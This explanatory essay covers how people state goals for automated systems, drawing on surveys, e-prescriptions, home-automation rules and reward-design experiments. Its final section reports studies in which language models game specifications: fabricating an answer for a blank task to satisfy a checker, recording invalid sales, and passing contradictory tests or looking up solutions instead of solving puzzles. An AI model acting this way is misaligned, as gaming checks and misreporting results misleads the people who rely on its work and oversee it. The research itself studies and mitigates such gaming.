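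People skip open-ended survey questions more often than closed ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. But Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether open answers reflect the concerns that matter to people, and found that on balance they do.

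The contrast between lists and open questions may also be too coarse. People appear to know more about politics when they can choose from a list. In a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample, *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* traced this mainly to the number and difficulty of the options, and less to a fundamental difference between the formats. Knowledge questions, unlike questions about preferences, have correct answers, but the result is still a reason to be wary of generalizing from one panel to all panels.

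Survey researchers have developed several habits that would suit people who design panels:

- They often run a pilot with open questions and build the list from the most common answers. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws similar advice from Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's experiments on question form: start with open questions and test a lot.
- The same review recommends a "don't know" option for anyone who wants informed opinions. On a panel, "no preference" would do this job and would stop a system from reading a forced choice as a real one.
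- Pew generally avoids lists that ask people to tick everything that applies, because it found that separate forced choices tend to give more accurate answers. If a panel lists things an agent must not do, an unticked box could mean that the user permits the action or that the user didn't read that far.
- Pew puts open questions near the beginning, because people who have just answered related closed questions are much more likely to mention what those questions raised. An "Anything else?" box at the bottom of a form has this problem, and moving it to the top would avoid it.

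Pew also finds that some respondents, especially those with less education or information, tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. It therefore prefers to offer a choice between alternatives. Asking a user "Is this correct?" under a form that software has filled in invites the same tendency. Offering two different completions would give the user something to compare.

Some survey methods don't carry over to forms for stating an AI system's goal. People completing a written questionnaire tend to pick options near the top, so Pew randomises the order. This spreads the bias evenly over the sample, which is enough for a pollster who wants overall percentages. It doesn't help a user who happens to see the wrong option first, because the AI system will act on that one person's answer.

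### Prescriptions that contradict themselves

Doctors who prescribe electronically fill in fields for the drug, dose and frequency, and can usually add a free-text note, which sometimes conflicts with the fields. *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (Turchin, Sawarkar et al., 2014) gives an example of a prescription that orders one capsule three times a day in one part and reads "take 2 tablets three times a day" in another.

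Researchers sampled 10,000 prescriptions from each of 96 months at Partners HealthCare, a network of hospitals and practices in Massachusetts, and used software to search for contradictions. The software flagged 175,725 prescriptions, or 18.4% of those with complete records. It missed about a quarter of real contradictions, and about 16% of its flags were wrong. These errors roughly cancel out, because two pharmacy students who checked 1,000 prescriptions by hand found 201 contradictions, a similar rate.

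The figure is high partly because every prescription in the sample had a note and the researchers excluded stock notes, such as "take with food", that couldn't conflict with the fields. Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009), in *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, looked at all 55,992 new prescriptions written at one hospital over four months. Pharmacists reported contradictions in 532 of them (0.95%), most often about the dose. About 20% of these errors, or roughly one in 500 new prescriptions, could have caused moderate to severe harm.

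One explanation is that the fields sometimes can't express what the doctor wants. According to *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists*, some systems force prescribers to pick directions they don't intend from a drop-down menu, and the prescribers then use the note to expand on their choice. Prescribers also use forms for purposes the designers didn't plan. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* examined a week of messages meant for starting a drug and found prescribers using them to cancel one, which risked a pharmacy missing the cancellation and dispensing the drug.

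But doctors also use the note when a suitable field exists. The Partners system had special forms for complicated regimens, such as doses that taper off or alternate, but doctors seldom used them. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the forms took too long to fill in and that doctors gained little from them, because the software rarely used the information to support decisions. Many doctors accepted the default values in the ordinary fields and typed the real prescription in the note. Other contradictions between field and note arose later, when someone edited one and forgot the other.

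People also put information in the wrong free-text box. PSNet, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's patient-safety site, summarises a 2020 article that examined 26,000 free-text orders of a type meant for non-medication matters. More than 42% contained medication information, which could lead to delayed or missed drugs. Adding a field therefore doesn't ensure that people will use it, and making a field compulsory may produce a default value instead of an answer.

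Changes to the form helped a little. In July 2006, the designers at Partners added "as directed" to the frequency menu, which lets a doctor refer to the note without stating a frequency that might contradict it. In January 2008, they added a reminder that the note should not conflict with the fields. Turchin and colleagues estimated how each change affected the number of contradictions per month, which averaged about 1,840 in each sample of 10,000.

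| Change to the form | Estimated effect per month | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "As directed" added to the frequency menu | 195 fewer | 92 to 299 fewer |
| Reminder when the doctor opened the note | 145 fewer | 15 to 276 fewer |
| A "Renew / Sign" button, unrelated to contradictions | 6 more | 104 fewer to 116 more |

The unrelated button served as a check that contradictions didn't fall after every update. But no group of doctors kept the old form, so something else may have contributed to the reductions. Even if the form changes caused all of the reductions, most contradictions remained, and the rate in the best month was still 15%.

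Doctors could already type "as directed" into the frequency field before 2006, but they may not have known this. Listing the option brought it to their attention, much as the pollsters' list may have reminded voters of the economy. The option removes the contradiction by taking the frequency out of the field. A pharmacist can still find the frequency in the note, but software that checks only the fields could no longer determine how often the patient should take the drug.

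A panel for an AI system could offer a similar option, such as "see my note". This should work well if the same model reads the fields and the note, but it would work badly if the fields went to one component, such as ordinary software that enforces a spending limit, and the note went to another.

*Free Text as Part of Electronic Health Record Orders* (Kazi, Handley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 329 safety reports from Pennsylvania that mentioned special instructions or comments on an order. In 62 reports, the instructions contradicted the order or other information, and in another 25, staff didn't see them. The error reached the patient in 243 of the 329 reports. Staff file these reports because something has gone wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often notes cause problems. An error that reaches a patient also doesn't always cause harm.

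A contradiction can be useful if someone notices it. Turchin and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, may have had a lower risk of serious bleeding if their prescriptions contradicted themselves. They suggest that pharmacists who noticed the conflict were more likely to counsel the patient. An AI system could likewise compare the fields a user fills in with the accompanying text and ask about any mismatch before acting. If its designers instead make one always override the other, the system will follow one instruction without anyone learning that it conflicted with another.

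Prescribing is an imperfect comparison for panels. Doctors have training, usually know which treatment they want, and have strong reasons to state it correctly, so ordinary users would probably make more mistakes. A pharmacist can also telephone the doctor about a prescription, whereas an AI agent may act on the form directly. Nobody involved is trying to score well on the prescription, so the contradictions are errors of expression and interpretation, not specification gaming.

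The evidence doesn't favour free text over fields. PSNet also summarises a study in which about half of the free-text patient directions on electronic prescriptions had at least one problem with details such as the dose or frequency. Pharmacy staff spent considerable time finding and correcting these problems, which occurred whether or not there was a structured field for the free text to contradict.

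### Home rules that are valid but wrong

Home-automation services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") let users build rules by choosing a trigger and an action from menus. The form accepts only combinations the software can run, so it prevents many mistakes people make when they write code. But users can still build a valid rule for the wrong behaviour.

Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, studied a common source of such rules. A trigger can be an event, which happens at a moment, such as the doorbell ringing, or a state, which lasts for a while, such as rain. The word "if" fits both, so a user can't tell from it whether a rule will run once when the rain starts or at any time while it is raining.

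Sixty people first interpreted ready-made rules. For rules triggered by a single event, they expected the action to start as soon as the event occurred in 76% of answers. For rules triggered by a single state, the share is 37% in the paper's text, but the counts in its chart add up to 22 of 120 answers, or 18%. The answers also depended on the particular state. When the trigger was "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 people expected the action at any time within the hour, but when it was "if it is raining", only 6 expected the action at any time during the rain.

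Another 42 people then built rules themselves, using a form modelled on IFTTT that allowed several triggers. One task was to make a rule that emails you on days when you get to work on time, with work starting at 9:00. Half the participants used the trigger "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". Taken literally, that rule runs only if the person walks in at exactly 9:00, so someone who arrives early gets no email. Only 12 participants built a correct rule, for example by choosing "I am currently at work" instead of "I arrive at work", the option next to it in the menu.

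In another task, participants had to keep the thermostat off as much as possible but set it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit whenever the temperature outside was below 40. Thirty-three people built a rule to turn the heating on, but only six of them also built one to turn it off again. The other 27 people's rules would have left the heating on after the first cold night until someone turned it off.

Some participants thought the heating would turn itself off, but that doesn't explain all the missing rules. When Huang and Cakmak later asked about a similar rule, 27 of the 42 participants correctly answered that the thermostat would stay on. Comparing the counts shows that at least 12 people must have understood this and still left out the second rule. A clearer label might have helped the people who misunderstood, but the others needed a question on the form about what should happen when the cold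 weather ended.

#### Clearer words and better questions

Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, replaced "if" in rules with "when" for events and "while" for states. A rule might then read "When it stops raining, while somebody is at home, open the windows." Thirty students with no programming experience read rules in both formats and predicted what would happen. They were right 79% of the time with "when" and "while", compared with 64% with "if" (p = 0.005).

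Each student judged only three scenarios in each format, and the students were reading rules, not writing them. They had also read a tutorial about events and states, and the rules showed the two in different colours, so the benefit of the new words might be larger without this help. The students' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both formats, with no significant difference, which suggests that people reading the "if" rules often didn't realise they had misunderstood them.

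*Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a qualitative study, argues that accurate wording solves only part of the problem, because the software's own categories must also separate events from states. Norman's refrigerator example raised the same distinction between a misleading label and a missing control. If the menu offers only the event "I arrive at work", renaming that option won't let anyone express the state "I am at work".

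Confusing events with states is one of many problems. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorts the faults in such rules into ten classes. In its study, 153 people predicted what various rules would do, and most classes of fault made the rules' behaviour harder to predict. One example from this research, repeated by Zancanaro and colleagues, is a rule that orders a pizza if the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop. The software checks the rule repeatedly, so it keeps ordering pizzas while the user is nearby.

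With another kind of form, people state what should be true and software writes the rules. A user might specify that the heating should never be on when it is warmer than 40 degrees outside, and the software would write the rule that turns it off. In a test of AutoTap, a system of this kind, novices made significantly fewer mistakes than they did with ordinary rules. But when other researchers asked 447 people to write such requirements, more than 90% succeeded in some scenarios and nobody succeeded in others.

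People also have trouble correcting rules after seeing them fail. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave 30 people a simulated home whose rules were almost right. One set of rules, for example, kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants using the ordinary form often could not fix the rules. Others could mark moments on a timeline when a device should or shouldn't have acted, or let the software infer those moments from their manual corrections. The software then proposed changes to the rules, and these participants were significantly more successful. Users may find it easier to judge particular cases than to state a rule that covers them all.

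### Stating the same rules in ordinary language

A language model could remove some of these problems because, unlike the software that runs home rules, it does not have to take every trigger literally. Given the faulty rule about arriving at work, a model would probably infer that the user wanted to reward punctuality. It could also write the rule from a plain request, so the user would not have to choose between an event and a state.

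Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026), in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, built a chat assistant for household reminders. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to ask what the user wanted to remember and when, and then converted the answers into a short program. For a reminder about a stove left on, the program has to store whether the front door was open at the previous check and compare this with the current reading. The comparison lets the program detect an event (the door has just opened) rather than a state (the door is open). The user of a form would have had to work out this step.

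In the first study, 40 people wrote 233 reminders, and the system's accuracy was 45.5%. People phrased their reminders in very different ways and often left out necessary details. After studying these conversations, the researchers redesigned the system, and accuracy rose to 76.7% in a second study with ten new people. The second sample is small, and the researchers had also updated the lists of activities and sensors the system could recognise, so better conversation may not account for the whole gain.

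Neither study had people create the same reminders with a form, so the results don't show which interface is more accurate. They do show that free text leaves plenty of room for error, even for a goal as modest as a household reminder. GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and current models would probably write better programs from the same requests, but they would still have to ask about some of the missing details. For example, someone who wants a reminder to take food out of the microwave "if I forget" has not said how long the food must sit before it counts as forgotten, and households would differ on the answer.

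## Experiments with people who set and check numerical objectives

Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning often state an entire goal in numbers. They list the features of a situation that matter and give each one a weight, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the highest total. Such a reward function is an extreme version of a structured input panel because its fixed fields accept only numbers, with no room for a written note.

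The agent also optimises directly for the entries, unlike the systems in the experiments on forms and prompts. In a small enough simulation, researchers can calculate which behaviour scores highest under a set of entries and compare it with the behaviour the person wanted.

### Four numbers in a gridworld

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave such a panel to 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. The participants had to make an agent eat as much as possible in Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and in each it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for a single step and fails if the agent is thirsty. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water.

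The panel had four fields, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and participants could set each field from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had 55 minutes to train agents, watch the results and revise their choices before submitting a final version. Designers of the ten best agents would earn a $10 bonus.

A simple reward of 1 for the two states without hunger and 0 for the other two would have worked with any of the available algorithms. But 97% of participants added something, such as a reward for not being thirsty, to guide the agent towards the food. The researchers in the brick-stacking experiment added partial rewards for the same reason, but in their case the rewards were necessary.

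Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward for every placement of the food and water. They did not rely on a trained agent, so poor learning couldn't explain a failure. In 16 of the 30 submissions (53%), the reward failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one placement an agent maximising that reward would eat less than it could have. With only 30 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%.

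The failures depended heavily on where the food and water were placed. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the two were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The software picked a new placement for each training run, so some participants may have seen their reward succeed several times without seeing a placement where it failed. This fits the assumption behind inverse reward design that designers write rewards for the situations they have in mind.

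### Judging each state separately

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the states, giving the best state the highest number, the worst the lowest, and the others something in between. One participant said of a middle value, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". But the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so an agent can earn more by staying indefinitely in a fairly good state than by passing through bad states to reach the best one. Only 30% of participants said anything that took this into account.

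The following entries are invented, but they rank the states in a sensible order.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.8 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 |

Suppose the food is a four-step walk from the water. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty spends about 90% of its time hungry but not thirsty, and the rest both hungry and thirsty. Its average reward per step is

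0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62.

An agent that follows the intended cycle walks to the food in four steps, eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty, and then takes five steps to walk back and drink. Its average is

(4 × 0.8 + 10 × 1 − 5 × 1) / 19 = 0.43.

The agent therefore earns more reward by staying at the water and never eating. This rough illustration leaves out the chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food, which would slightly reduce the reward from the intended cycle.

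Lowering the second entry from 0.8 to 0.4 helps only in some placements. By the same rough calculation, staying at the water now yields a reward of 0.26 per step. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the walk takes between three and nine steps. The intended cycle yields 0.42 per step with the shortest walk and 0.12 with the longest. The same four numbers would pass a test in one placement and fail in the other, as happened to 11 of the participants.

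The panel is misleading in the same way as the controls on Norman's refrigerator. Each of its four fields looks like a separate rating of how good a state is, but the right value for each depends on the other three and on the length of the walk. People can know this and still choose the wrong number. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but gave that state 0.5 in their own submission, which failed when the food and water were far apart.

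### Entries that depend on other settings

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward, meaning they tuned it to one algorithm or its settings and it did worse with others. The 22 were those who tried more than one reward and whose submission worked in the easiest placements. One of them tried a reward with which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, then submitted another with which the same algorithm kept it fed for about 0.2.

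The test for overfitting was fairly lenient. A participant counted as overfitting if any of their earlier rewards beat the final one by four fed steps per 200-step episode, with any of three standard algorithms. The test also left out how the rewards performed with the participant's own algorithm. Some of the 15 may therefore simply have picked a worse reward.

A larger simulation gives firmer evidence that the effect of an entry depends on the rest of the system. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 sets of four reward values and varied the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The rankings of the sets at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). One set kept the agent fed for about 6 steps per episode at 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. These scores cover the whole training period,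 so they partly reflect how fast the agent learned.

Few users of an ordinary panel would know such a setting exists. A company could keep every slider in place but change what a user's saved entries produce by replacing the model behind them.

Engineers usually deal with these problems by trial and error, which fixes only the loopholes that someone notices. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had refined their most recent reward function this way, and seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole and rewritten the function to close it.

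### One setting for everything, or one for each situation

Booth and colleagues' participants needed a single set of numbers that worked in every placement. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can handle each situation separately. Thirty online participants got five maps and a set of sliders for weighting the types of terrain, and saw the route a simulated robot should take on each map. In the joint condition, one slider setting had to produce the right route on all five maps. In the separate condition, participants set the sliders again for each map, and software combined the five settings.

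Another 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm. Their four sliders set the weights on the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

Across the two experiments, separate settings took 51.4% less time on average. They also led to 69.8% less regret, measured against the best possible behaviour, when the robot faced new situations. Participants rated the separate process much easier.

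Both conditions used the same sliders, so the difference came from how the panel divided the task. Most maps contained only some of the terrains, and a participant working on one map could ignore the terrains it lacked. In the joint condition, a change that corrected the route on one map could spoil it on another. Suppose a third of all slider settings give the right route on any one map. If the maps were unrelated, only one setting in 243 would work on all five. The real maps have more working settings in common than this, since the true weights suit all of them, but fewer settings still worked in the joint condition than on a single map.

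The software combined the separate settings using a form of inverse reward design, and this inference alone could have explained the result. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the joint settings. The separate settings still produced significantly less regret.

In follow-up experiments with 240 more people, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When all five were present, participants in either condition had to weigh all the terrains at once, and when only two were present, the trade-off was trivial. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

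Easy maps also had a less obvious drawback. If many slider settings produce the right route, a person finds one quickly, but the software gets little information about which weights are correct, and regret on new maps rises. A designer who asks only easy questions can therefore reduce the errors people make in stating their goals while increasing the errors the software makes in interpreting them.

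Ratner and colleagues' participants could see the right route and had only to find numbers that matched it. The researchers acknowledge that real designers would have to come up with the desired behaviour themselves. Designers who don't yet know how much room a robot should leave around a vase might give inconsistent answers from one scene to the next, and the software would have to average them.

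### Checking an objective by reading it

A person who can't work out the right entries might still recognise wrong ones. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true throughout a period or at some point within it. They found 25 papers that described such rules as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested its rules on anyone but its own authors.

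In one experiment, 62 people looked at positions in a simple game of capture the flag, along with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules were impossible to obey or whether a team could obey them and still lose. The last possibility has the same form as specification gaming.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved every one would have averaged 50%. Participants approved rules more often than not, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan was enough to make the rules invalid.

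Accuracy did not differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, indented English and decision trees, though people preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the field that uses such formulas, tended to score higher but were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, and concluded that the logic was still tricky even when people showed their work.

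A precise specification can therefore still leave a wide gulf of evaluation. The result also casts doubt on the common design in which software fills in a form and the user confirms it with a button. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, and pairing each specification with examples of the behaviour it permits, but they didn't test either idea. Their participants were new to the game and lost little by being wrong, so people checking a familiar form with their own money at stake might do better.

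### Finding the case that exposes the error

Examples help only if they include the situations in which the objective fails. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a tool that looks for such situations before an engineer puts a robot into use. It works in a loop:

1. The designer sets weights that produce good behaviour in a few situations.
2. The tool uses inverse reward design to estimate a range of other weights that the designer might really want.
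3. It searches a large collection of simulated situations for the one in which the designer's response would narrow that range the most.
4. The designer watches what the robot does there and revises the weights.

They tested the tool with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who set six weights for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The weights covered speed, control effort, lane position, and distance from other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. For comparison, the experts also revised their weights after seeing random situations and after seeing the most crowded ones. On new roads, the weights set with the tool led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, including collisions and driving off the road.

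Crowded roads were poor tests because the experts' earlier revisions had often already dealt with crowding. In one case, a crash happened on a fairly empty road with two other cars. The tool also found near misses that the experts judged to be bad driving. A search for violations alone would not have found these, because they broke none of the seven criteria.

A similar tool for the flight form might find an itinerary that has an overnight stop and costs just under the traveller's price ceiling, then ask the traveller whether the agent should book it. Judging one itinerary is easier than foreseeing every bad one. But the tool can find only situations that the simulator contains, so if the simulator has no baggage fees, the tool will never find a fare with a hidden baggage fee.

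### Comparing the numbers with a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a check that doesn't require training an agent. A person ranks several examples of behaviour from best to worst, and software ranks the same examples by the total reward each would earn. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

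(agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs,

so it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a self-driving car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order but, as in Hungry-Thirsty, their sizes are wrong. A reckless way of driving that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather the car stayed parked. The four options form six pairs, and the rankings disagree on one of them, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. To reverse that pair, the designer would have to set the reward for a crash below −90.

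In their experiment, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 examples of behaviour, which stood in for a task expert's views. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time and reported a lower workload. These figures leave out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

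Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Every participant watched 15 pairs of video clips, knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

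| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average changes to the weights | 50 | 44 |
| Agents' success in landing on the pad | 20% | 63% |

The difference in landings was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The 20% average and its standard error match one perfect reward and four complete failures, so a single participant could have changed the result considerably. The simulation's standard reward achieved 100%.

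The coefficient added no new information, since participants in both groups could have compared the totals for each pair themselves, but it saved those who had it from keeping count. They still needed dozens of adjustments. Muslimani and colleagues then removed the sliders and had software learn the eight weights from the expert's judgements of 148 pairs of clips, using a version of the coefficient as its target. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who had the coefficient.

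When software learns reward weights from people's comparisons, people don't have to choose the numbers themselves, but any proxy they use in the comparisons carries over into the weights. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, researchers wanted an aggressive driving style. They labelled pairs of drives partly by how often the car hit others or left the track, which was supposed to indicate competitive driving. The learned weights removed almost all of the penalty for collisions. Compared with agents trained on the default reward, the new agents collided and left the track more often, but they did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in better positions.

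### Letting a model revise the reward

Language models can now take over the whole cycle of writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods for doing this on 21 simulated robotics tasks. The researchers withheld each task's hand-written reward from the model.

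The agents' scores tended to rise over several rounds, with smaller gains in later rounds, but the rewards did not move closer to the hand-written ones. The researchers measured this with a distance that is 0 when two rewards favour the same behaviour. On a set of ten robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.65 for random rewards, while most methods began at around 0.2 and stayed close to it. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

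That isn't necessarily a fault, because different rewards can teach the same task and the hand-written reward is only another proxy. Some of the hand-written rewards were easy to exploit. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A robot that the researchers scripted to hop while facing backwards earned a comparable score. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

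Watching a video would not reliably reveal that last failure. Two of the researchers watched clips of the agents and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings agreed fairly closely with the benchmark scores on the robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly on the tasks that involved assisting a patient (0.36), where success can depend on forces that a camera doesn't capture. The researchers expect models that judge videos to have the same difficulty, and recommend giving them measurements such as speed. The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the research. But any viewer would miss forces that a video doesn't show, and a person who checks an agent's work from a summary such as "Your flight is confirmed" can likewise miss what the summary leaves out.

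### Which stage each aid addresses

All of these aids try to reduce specification error, but they intervene at different points and rely on different things.

| Aid | Stage it mainly addresses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sliders for each situation | Expression | Situations that each involve only a few trade-offs |
| Rules that people can read | Checking | Readers who look for ways the rules could fail |
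| Test cases chosen by software | Checking, then expression | A simulator that contains the failures |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Checking | An accurate ranking of varied examples |
| Weights learned from comparisons | Expression | Comparisons based on the real aim |
| Rewards that a model writes and revises | Expression | A score or judge that can detect what matters |

An advantage of a numerical panel over a paragraph of prose is that software can apply the numbers to any example, which lets it calculate the alignment coefficient and search for revealing test cases. Experts still made mistakes with the four entries in the Hungry-Thirsty panel, but the panel made it possible to find those mistakes before anyone deployed the agent. Users lose this advantage if the software shows them only the completed entries, because people are poor at checking those by reading.

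The studies offer little evidence about the first stage, forming the aim. Booth and colleagues told participants to maximise eating, Ratner and colleagues showed them the correct route, and both groups led by Muslimani gave them an expert's preferences. He and Dragan let their experts decide how they wanted the car to drive, so the study had no true reward for comparison and counted violations instead. The test cases may have helped the experts discover what they wanted, but the violation counts can't show whether they did that or helped the experts better express what they already had in mind.

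The aids all give the agent a better objective, but the agent still optimises it just as literally. The agents in these experiments had no background knowledge, whereas a language model could in principle use such knowledge to infer that the designer did not intend an agent that never eats.

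## Tests of AI models under different kinds of specification

The formal models and the experiments with people suggest four predictions about how language models will respond to an incomplete or faulty specification:

1. Asking about an item reduces failures on that item, because the answer becomes part of the specification.
2. Failures persist on items nobody listed, as the theorem on omitted aims implies for a literal optimiser.
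3. A visible score draws effort away from the prose beside it, as Wang and Huang's model implies.
4. Clearer input helps little when the model already knows the aim, because it tells the model nothing new.

Researchers have tested versions of these predictions by rewording instructions, adding options and changing what the model can see. They wrote every instruction themselves, so nobody compared a form with a text box. The results show how models respond to differences an interface might create in a specification, but not how often a particular interface would create them.

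### Naming a shortcut and letting the model stop

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a different opportunity for gaming in each of their eight settings. For example, a customer-service bot could withhold the link for rating its performance from angry customers. A sales assistant could meet its quota by recording sales that didn't count. In two coding settings, one of the tests required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all.

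Their data-entry setting resembles a form with an empty field. The model had to complete several small tasks, each described in a separate file, but one of the files was blank. The model also had information about a loose automatic check, which would look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code, invented a summary of the missing article and submitted it.

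The researchers then added an instruction to skip any task the model could not solve. The rate of gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A "don't know" option in a survey similarly gives people an alternative to making up an answer.

Permission to stop reduced gaming less in the coding settings. Across the three settings with an impossible task, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models gamed about as often as before or slightly more.

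Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told the models, in each of the eight settings, not to use the specific shortcut being measured. The average rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. Gaming almost vanished in the sales setting but fell only a little in the coding settings.

Coding may be harder to fix because the model faces two conflicting specifications. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written description of each task. A program could then pass only by violating the description, so they counted every pass as cheating. The conflict is similar to the one in electronic prescriptions whose fields contradict their notes.

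The prompt's wording greatly affected how often models cheated on short, self-contained problems. The loosest of four prompts told the model to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, though it was impossible to do both. With this prompt, or a slightly stricter one that left out the instruction to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test and not to tailor the code to the tests, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

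On larger software projects, similar rewording achieved much less, and a working exit achieved more.

| Tasks | Change | GPT-5's cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Strict wording replaces loose wording | 92% | 1% |
| Larger projects | Strict wording replaces loose wording | 66% | 54% |
| Larger projects | The model can end the run and call for a person | 54% | 9% |

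The strict wording told the model to stop, but the software still made it complete a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failed tests. The exit option let the model end the run. It also cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw a similar split between OpenAI and Claude models in separate experiments. A designer who adds a "stop and ask me" setting to a panel should therefore check that it works with the model the panel uses.

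A ban can also clear up real ambiguity. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 security puzzles and tools that included web search. They audited every run for two kinds of cheating: looking up a published solution, and taking the answer from the test system itself. Some runs had no instruction about either, some had a short instruction that banned both, and some had a longer one that listed the banned actions and warned that a correct answer obtained by cheating would count as a failure.

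| Instruction | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks solved honestly | Tasks solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 26.1% | 15.4% |
| Short ban | 18.6% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| Detailed ban with a penalty | 8.5% | 34.4% | 2.2% |

The models solved more puzzles honestly with a ban than without one, so the bans improved behaviour without lowering performance. Some of the behaviour in the first row may be misreading rather than gaming, because a model with a search tool and no rule against looking up solutions could reasonably think it was allowed to do so. The detailed ban listed the banned actions more fully, as a panel might, but it also changed the stated scoring so that cheating no longer brought any benefit. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

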